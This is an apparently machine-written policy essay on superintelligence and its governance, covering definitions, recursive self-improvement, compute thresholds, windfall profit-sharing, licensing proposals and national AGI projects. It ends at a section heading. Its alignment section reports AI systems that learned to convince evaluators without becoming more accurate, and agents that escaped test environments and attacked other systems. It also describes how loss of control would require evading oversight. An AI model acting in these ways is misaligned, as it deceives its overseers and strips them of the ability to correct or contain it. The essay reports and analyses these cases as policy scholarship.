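# Superintelligence as a Policy Target: How Governments Might Steer Highly Capable AI While Preserving Democratic Control

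## What superintelligence means and what governments can do about it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all fields of thought. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, but legislators, officials and AI companies have started to treat it as a policy target, something around which a state arranges its spending, laws and diplomacy. Some of them want their own country to build it first. Others expect somebody to build it and want society to be ready, and still others want to delay or ban it. They use the word to mean rather different things.

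### What counts as superintelligence

Much of the discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition applies regardless of what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no single person can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

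Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the laboratory Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their definition of superintelligence is stricter than Bostrom's, because it requires the system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and people with unlimited tools could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

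OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which AI the humans may use. If they may use the superintelligent system itself, then it must do as well alone as it does with people helping, a test that Genewein and colleagues considered and set aside. If they may use only last year's model, a system could pass and still perform worse than a well-run research institute. The standard also rises every year as the assistants improve. This is tolerable in a discussion paper, but a criminal offence needs a firmer definition. The September 2026 bills to prohibit superintelligence contain their own definitions.

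In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also proposed a scale of AI abilities. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system reaches level 2 when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, level 3 at the 90th, level 4 at the 99th, and level 5 when it exceeds all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale and labels level 5 artificial superintelligence. The scale rates breadth separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at level 5 as a narrow system. Lord Tarassenko, in the *Superintelligent AI Debate* of January 2026 in Britain's upper house, called this the best definition available. But it compares the machine with individual humans, so a system could reach level 5 and still fall short of what Genewein and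 colleagues require.

All of these definitions measure AI against people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised skills, and that the better measure is how quickly a system picks up important new ones. The objection has some practical force, because today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, beat experts at some tasks but fail at easy ones. Genewein and colleagues report that these models recently produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Those results do not make the models superintelligent on any definition above. But a law that applies only once AI surpasses people in nearly every field may come into force long after AI has passed them in the one field, such as hacking, that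 worries a government most. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that poor measurement already makes it hard for policymakers to write effective rules.

### Recursive self-improvement

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. The usual reason given is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, and these do the next round better or faster. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. AI can write better code and design better chips for the next system. It can produce the data the next system learns from, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go. And a large group of AI agents can divide up its work, specialise, and use the resources this saves to add more agents.

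How fast the loop accelerates depends on how strong the feedback is. If the AI's research ability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A, so that dA/dt = kA, it grows exponentially and doubles at a steady interval. If the proportional growth rate also rises with A, say dA/dt = kA², then A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kA₀). This hyperbolic growth is where talk of a "singularity" comes from. Nothing physical grows like that for long. Experiments take time, chip factories take years to build, and somebody has to check whether the new system is better. Such delays typically slow growth and bend the curve into an S, but nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research.

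Parts of the loop are already running. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, the company's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of newly merged code in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Observers in *RSI Is the New AGI* argue more generally that carrying out engineers' requests is still far from organising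 and judging the research. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds above 60% that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a state can act

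Governments can intervene at several stages in the making of a frontier model. Developers first collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data, where copyright and privacy law apply. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as particularly sensitive to policies on chips and data. In post-training, people and automatic checkers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The developer then adds filters and tools and releases the model. It can keep the weights and sell access, which lets it withdraw the model later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

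Companies also run models internally before release, and outsiders know little about what happens during that period. Recursive self-improvement would take place then, so rules that apply only after release would miss it.

Pre-training is the easiest stage to see from outside because it needs so many chips and so much money. This makes it attractive to regulate with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, if a law set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could reach the same performance five years later with 3⁵, or 243, times less computation, around 4 × 10²³ operations, and the law would not apply. Developers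 can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A legislature would have to keep updating the threshold or add tests of what a model can do.

The levers themselves are mostly familiar from other industries. OpenAI's paper, in The Decoder's account, supplies four of the examples below.

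| Lever | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pays for, or shares the risk of, what AI needs | OpenAI's proposed public-private partnerships for high-voltage power lines |
| Taxing | Takes part of the gains | OpenAI's proposed corporate taxes on sustained returns from AI |
| Owning | Holds shares on the public's behalf | OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund, which would pay its returns to citizens |
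| Testing | Examines models for dangerous abilities | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity until an authority approves it | Approval before sale, as medicines regulators require for new drugs |
| Restricting inputs | Limits who can get chips or data | US export controls on advanced chips for China |
| Prohibiting | Makes an activity an offence | The bills of September 2026 against superintelligence |
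| Negotiating | Agrees rules or shares information with other states | OpenAI's proposed global network of AI institutes |

Some of these policy tools can be much weaker than their names suggest. The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on establishing it in law and legally requiring companies to give it access to their models. Even then, the institute could only report its findings unless it also had the power to block a release. The public wealth fund is also incomplete as a proposal, because OpenAI did not specify where its money would come from.

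### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train models on examples and rewards and cannot write the aims in directly. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for the aim. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Solving alignment would still leave open whose aims the system serves. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would obey a would-be dictator who controlled it, which is why OpenAI's proposals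 include audits for "hidden loyalties" in models.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that this requires a system with abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, a tendency to use them against its overseers, and a deployment that gives it enough access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain these abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. The report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but its evidence ends in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments during training and attacked other systems. The report also mentions a slower route, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that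 they lose control without any machine resisting them.

### Three kinds of target

A government that wants to be the first to reach superintelligence needs money, electricity, chips and secrecy. Its laws speed up permits for data centres, fund research, protect model weights from theft and keep chips away from rivals. These laws don't need a careful definition of superintelligence, because nobody is punished for failing to reach it.

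Preparing for superintelligence requires different laws. OpenAI told governments that incremental policy updates would not be enough, and its ideas include new taxes, audits of the most advanced models, and income support that starts automatically when measures of disruption cross a set level. Many of these would be defensible even if superintelligence never came, which is an advantage. But they more or less presuppose its arrival, and the taxes and benefits leave open whether a company should go ahead with developing it.

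A state that wants to delay or prevent superintelligence needs inspectors, penalties, and a definition that courts can apply before such a system exists. It will eventually also need an agreement with other states, because a ban in one country may just move the work to another. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of both AGI and superintelligence. Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between those who want to prepare for superintelligence and those who want to prevent it is about whether a ban could be enforced. The disagreement with those who want their country to build it first is mainly about alignment, because it matters little which country wins if the winner cannot control what it has built.

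Governments can combine these aims, but the laws conflict. Quickly approving a giant data centre helps a state that is racing to build superintelligence, but undermines one that is trying to stop its development. A wealth fund that pays citizens out of AI profits would give voters a reason to want those profits to grow, which could make a later ban harder to pass.

### Three questions about democratic control

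Democratic control is the public's power, through elected and accountable bodies, to determine who decides whether anyone builds such AI and how fast, who commands it, and whether the public can later reverse the decision.

Suppose an elected president approves a secret state project to build superintelligence. The decision to build it is at least partly democratic, since the person who made it won an election. Democratic control over the system's use is more doubtful, because the president and a few officials would command it, and neither legislators nor judges can check orders they do not know about. The decision would not be democratically reversible, because voters cannot reject a policy they have never heard of. By the time they learn of it, the system may already exist, under the command of someone who now has less to fear from an election.

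Open debate does not guarantee a better result. A parliament could debate publicly for a year and then vote to publish the weights of a very powerful model. The decision would be democratic, and no single person or group would control the model, but no later parliament could reverse the release.

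## 1965 to 2024: From a hypothesis to the first requests for regulation

The argument that machines could improve themselves into superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could start recursive self-improvement, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Collections such as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* leave out this condition, although much of the later policy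 debate is about it.

Good's premises show only that the machine could make one improvement that people could not, which is not enough to establish an explosion. If each further improvement is harder to find than the last, the machines keep getting better but the gains shrink. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument does not depend on the date. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and devoted the paper to a theory of how brains work rather than to what governments should do.

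### A lead large enough to rule

Governments play a larger part in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The project might then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency powerful enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The term describes only how much power the agency has, so a singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

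Whether a lead becomes decisive depends mostly on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% more capable (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable (2⁶). Historically, leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so fast enough growth could turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one.

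Bostrom expected that large powers who saw superintelligence coming might monitor the projects or take them over. Big projects would be easy to monitor, but small ones kept secret from the start would be very hard. These powers might also fail to see it coming, particularly if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Bostrom separated the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. This matters a lot for democratic control, because ten thousand engineers can build a system that only five people control.

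The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, in a reply that KatjaGrace published alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else. This is a good objection to the idea that a few programmers could do so, but it is weaker against a project that spends $100 billion, which by the same arithmetic would need only a 100-fold jump. Christiano also thought that a state would be more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm would be to rob the world.

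Forethought's *AGI and World Government* later restated Bostrom's concern as a question of who would decide whether power is shared. After a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project could disarm other military powers and block rival projects. It might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

To distribute the gains, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be built solely for everyone's benefit and guided by moral ideals that most people hold. Developers would first adopt it as a voluntary moral norm, and states could later write it into law and treaties. A firm might, for example, promise to share with everyone any profits above a trillion dollars a year. States could make a similar promise about any country whose economy exceeded 90% of world output. The principle does not give the people it is meant to benefit a vote on whether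 anyone builds superintelligence.

### Policy for people who disagree about values

A government that wants to act on any of this faces citizens who disagree about equality, liberty and how much the distant future matters. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) tried to avoid taking sides. They assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century, and asked in which direction this should shift people's views on policy, whatever views they started with.

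They called this a "vector field" approach. A vector field puts an arrow at every point on a map, as a weather chart does for wind. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how somebody who holds that position should shift it given the prospect of superintelligence. In their notation, X is the emphasis a person thinks states should give to some objective today, such as economic equality. Y is a set of special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, and f_Y(X) is the emphasis the same person should give to the objective in those circumstances. In the simplest case the function adds a fixed amount, f_Y(X) = X + c. A libertarian and a socialist would then move the same distance towards equality and remain as far apart as before. The function can also be more complicated, for instance if some kinds of inequality stop mattering while others become more important.

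The method works only if the arrows show some pattern. If superintelligence had different and unrelated policy implications for every ideology, f would be a lookup table, and analysts would have to go back to arguing about whose values are right. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everybody to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two countries more reason to attack the other, that pattern would not count as a recommendation for both to attack more. For each special circumstance, Bostrom and colleagues then identify what it makes more important and turn that into a criterion for judging policies. The criteria fall into four groups.

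Efficiency concerns the total benefit from superintelligence, including whether humanity survives to enjoy it. Developers who race to be first have reason to skimp on safety research and refuse delays for testing, so people should give caution more weight here than they normally would. Bostrom and colleagues go further with a criterion they call conditional stabilisation. If someone invented a cheap doomsday device, and only drastic measures could prevent a catastrophe, some actor should be able to take those measures in time. The options they mention include a singleton and intensive global surveillance. But the efficiency criteria also include "expeditious progress", meaning that safe superintelligence eventually arrives and its benefits come soon.

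Allocation is about who gets what. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction from it, so anyone who cares about fairness at all has a reason to give her a share of the gains. Great wealth would also make generosity more affordable. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 each per year would cost about $304 trillion, several times world output in 2017, but only about 5% of a $6,000 trillion economy. Bostrom and colleagues infer that in a world so rich, it matters less whether the powerful are very generous than whether they are generous at all. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

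The population criteria deal with digital minds, AI systems that might have interests of their own. If a democracy gave such minds the vote and copying one cost $100, anybody with $100 million could add a million voters who share the original's opinions. The democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let the rich buy elections. One solution the paper considers is to make votes heritable, so that a voter who creates a copy must split the vote with it. Digital minds also raise a moral concern, because people could mistreat huge numbers of them in a data centre without noticing.

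Process concerns how decisions get made. Consent makes many transactions legitimate today, but it would mean little if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anybody into almost any deal. Contracts might then bind people only if they had an AI adviser. Events might also move too fast for treaties, so Bostrom and colleagues want institutions that can decide quickly and enforce decisions globally, or a way to slow AI development enough for existing institutions to keep up. The second option, which they put in brackets, became a major subject of argument in 2026.

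The method can show that a government should give more weight to both safety and speed, but not how much more to give each. A government that has to approve or reject a particular training run needs to know which matters more. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the answer depends on one's values. People who hope that superintelligence will extend their own lives have a reason to hurry, while those who care mainly about future generations can accept a delay. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they leave the design of actual policies to others.

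It is also less neutral than it looks, because someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence will not accept its eventual development as a gain in efficiency. The arrows also give rather little guidance on who should be in charge. The criteria for process require wisdom, technical understanding and speed from "some agency (individual or collective, centralized or distributed)", which a competent autocracy could satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues do list legitimacy, participation and accountability as principles that superintelligence might undermine, but they treat it as an open question whether political participation would keep its value once an AI could work out everyone's preferences by itself.

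### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom's suggestion that firms should share extreme profits became a detailed proposal a few years later. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out a binding promise by AI firms to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. The payments would rise in brackets, like an income tax, and the brackets would grow with the world economy.

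Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Size of the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

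The firm owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

A firm should be willing to sign because it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that if a firm has a 1% chance of earning such a windfall by 2060, the promise costs it about $650 million today, discounted at roughly 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost is also their main legal argument, since American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was expected to cost when the managers agreed to it. But the argument weakens as the technology improves and a windfall becomes more likely. At a 30% chance, the same promise would cost nearly $20 billion, and shareholders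 would start to question it.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. But a windfall clause, they argue, needs only the agreement of individual firms, not a political majority, and it could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way for sharing AI profits, given doubts that taxes would be enough if a few laboratories captured most of those profits. The first advantage is awkward, though, because it leaves the public with no say in the firms' promises. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that voters could elect some of the people who distribute the money, or that individuals could have the right to challenge them in court, but neither measure would let the public stop a firm from building the AI that produces the windfall.

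The windfall clause might still affect how firms build advanced AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses it as a way to make competition between developers safer. If the winner has to share its profits with the losers, each developer has less to gain from cutting corners on safety. That assumes the firms are competing for money. A company that wants to be first because it distrusts its rivals, or a state that wants military superiority, would lose little of what it wants by donating a tenth of the profits.

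A later working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), proposed that private companies should develop AGI, that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy their stock, and that the host state should commit not to seize those companies. Bostrom compares this with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2% of humanity, shared the project equally and foreigners got nothing, the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. Global stock ownership would be slightly more equal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

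The comparison works better for profits than for power. Americans who dislike a government project can vote out the president who runs it, if they know about it. Shareholders who buy more shares get more votes, and Bostrom's illustration includes a class of founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If these shares made up 1% of the stock and every other share had one vote, the founders would control 91% of the votes. But Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be spread widely, and his proposal would leave governments the power to regulate the company or halt its work.

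### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a difficulty that applies to all of these proposals, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive and slow.

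The Windfall Clause is an attempt to use the early stage, when it costs firms little to promise away trillions that are still hypothetical. Safety rules are harder to write this early because legislators have to guess what they are regulating. A rule from 2014 might have concentrated on programs that learn by playing games and missed language models. Superintelligence could also make the dilemma worse than it was for cars or television. A country can learn from its mistakes if the step from useful AI to superintelligence takes decades, but if it takes months, the early and late periods may both fall between two elections. That is a reason to prefer decisions that governments can easily reverse, such as granting licences that expire, over irreversible ones.

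### 2023: requests for a pause, a licence and an inspectorate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks the discussion spread beyond philosophy departments. On March 22 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also called for new regulators and for oversight of large concentrations of computing power.

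No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The letter had no mechanism for checking who complied, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors. Musk launched a competing company, xAI, that July. Still, the letter drew wide public attention to the question of who decides how fast AI develops.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead proposed a federal licensing agency at a US Senate hearing on May 16, but Congress passed no licensing law. The agency would have licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. It would also have set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would have checked compliance. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology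 itself. Licensing is a strong power because the state can refuse permission before harm occurs, but it can also keep out competitors who cannot afford the lawyers. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Altman said the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source developers, which answers part of the objection but would not help a well-funded newcomer at the frontier.

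Six days after the hearing, Altman and the OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The new authority would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability.

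The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. Model weights are harder to account for than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a thief can copy them onto a few disks. Large clusters of chips are a better equivalent, since they are expensive and use a great deal of electricity. The IAEA also depends on states' cooperation. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The powers that OpenAI described, particularly restricting deployment, also go well beyond accounting for material.

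Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They rejected stopping the development of superintelligence, arguing that this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. The public would therefore help set the rules for superintelligence without deciding whether to develop it.

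### The first official steps

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, he required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need the government's permission to proceed. The order needed no vote in Congress, so it was quick to issue and easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. In one sense the system worked as it should, since voters had chosen a new president who changed the policy. But when a safeguard can end at the next inauguration, companies have little way of knowing which rules will apply to a model they start planning today.

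Two days after Biden's order, the British government opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked eight decades earlier. The European Union and 28 countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain announced the institute that now tests frontier models, and the participants backed a scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Getting China and the United States to sign the same text was an achievement, but it was possible partly because the participants created no inspectorate and took on no binding duties.

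### Counting operations

Biden's order used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to specify which models it covered. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses 10²⁵. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties only in August 2026.

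A simple formula gives a model's approximate training computation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10¹² parameters that trains on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore requires 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the American threshold and twelve times the European one. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would need about 70 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $170 million.

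Lawmakers liked this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. OpenAI, which had asked Congress for licensing fifteen months earlier, opposed this milder bill, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier AI. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

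Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Wiener replied that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. Newsom had a point about size, but it supports adding capability tests to the bill at least as well as it supports a veto. California adopted a narrower law a year later.

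Compute was already fast becoming a worse guide to capability, as two models from 2024 show. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December. Both developers published the figures needed for the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion that it uses for any one token count in the formula.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
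|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.48 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 1.56 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The example above | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. A law that relied only on the EU's threshold for training computation would have imposed heavier duties on Meta for Llama 3.1, the weaker model, than on DeepSeek.

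OpenAI's o1, which the company previewed less than three weeks before Newsom's veto, raised a different problem for training thresholds. It does better on hard problems when it uses more computation to answer them, and a training threshold does not count that computation. Two users of the same model can therefore get quite different capabilities depending on how much computation they pay for. A general threshold can also miss specialised models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model might help someone design a pathogen.

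Thresholds are still useful because they identify, early, most of the companies that a regulator should be talking to. The EU Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities warrant it, and lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that it does not belong in that category. This is more sensible than relying on a fixed number, but officials must then judge what a model can do, which requires access to the model before its public release and staff who can test it.

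## 2024 to 2025: Proposals for a national project and for deterrence

Most proposals from 2023 and 2024 left private companies in charge of building advanced AI and focused on how governments could supervise them. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, argued in his online essay series *Situational Awareness* that a startup should not be in charge and that the United States should reach superintelligence before China did. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he was also an AI investor, so he had money at stake in the boom he predicted.

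### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

"IV. The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States will have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that private laboratories could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies. Protecting the weights also matters for safety. A project with a clear lead can delay a training run by three months to check whether its models are still under control, but it has no such lead if a rival has already copied the weights.

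He expected a joint venture between the cloud companies, the laboratories and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, rather than literal nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Close allies would join under an agreement like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power.

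For oversight, Aschenbrenner relied mainly on existing restraints on the military, such as courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggested in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. He promised "a sane chain of command" but admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would function, which is a large gap in the plan.

An August 2024 reply in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected to the timetable, arguing that if AGI was ten years away, governments had time for safety research and diplomacy and did not need desperate measures to win by 2027. That objection is weaker now that companies have begun to automate AI research. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues instead that forecasting an unavoidable race can help start one, even though Aschenbrenner said he was describing what would happen, not recommending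 it. Chinese officials who read that America will soon build a decisive weapon have a reason to begin their own project.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a race. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

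The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers use the term for the first of these standards, but the second is close to superintelligence, so a project manager could not tell from the definition when the project had succeeded.

The commission reasoned that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power. But by its own account the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, although China was advancing fast. It documented large Chinese investments and military uses of AI, but no crash programme to build AGI. American politicians made a serious mistake of this kind in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and the United States turned out to be ahead.

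The recommendation asks Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks for a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to serve the project before other customers. It does not specify which agency would run the programme, and neither measure creates an overseer. Congress would have to vote for the programme at the start, but multiyear contracts would give it fewer occasions to reconsider.

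### Gladstone AI's plan

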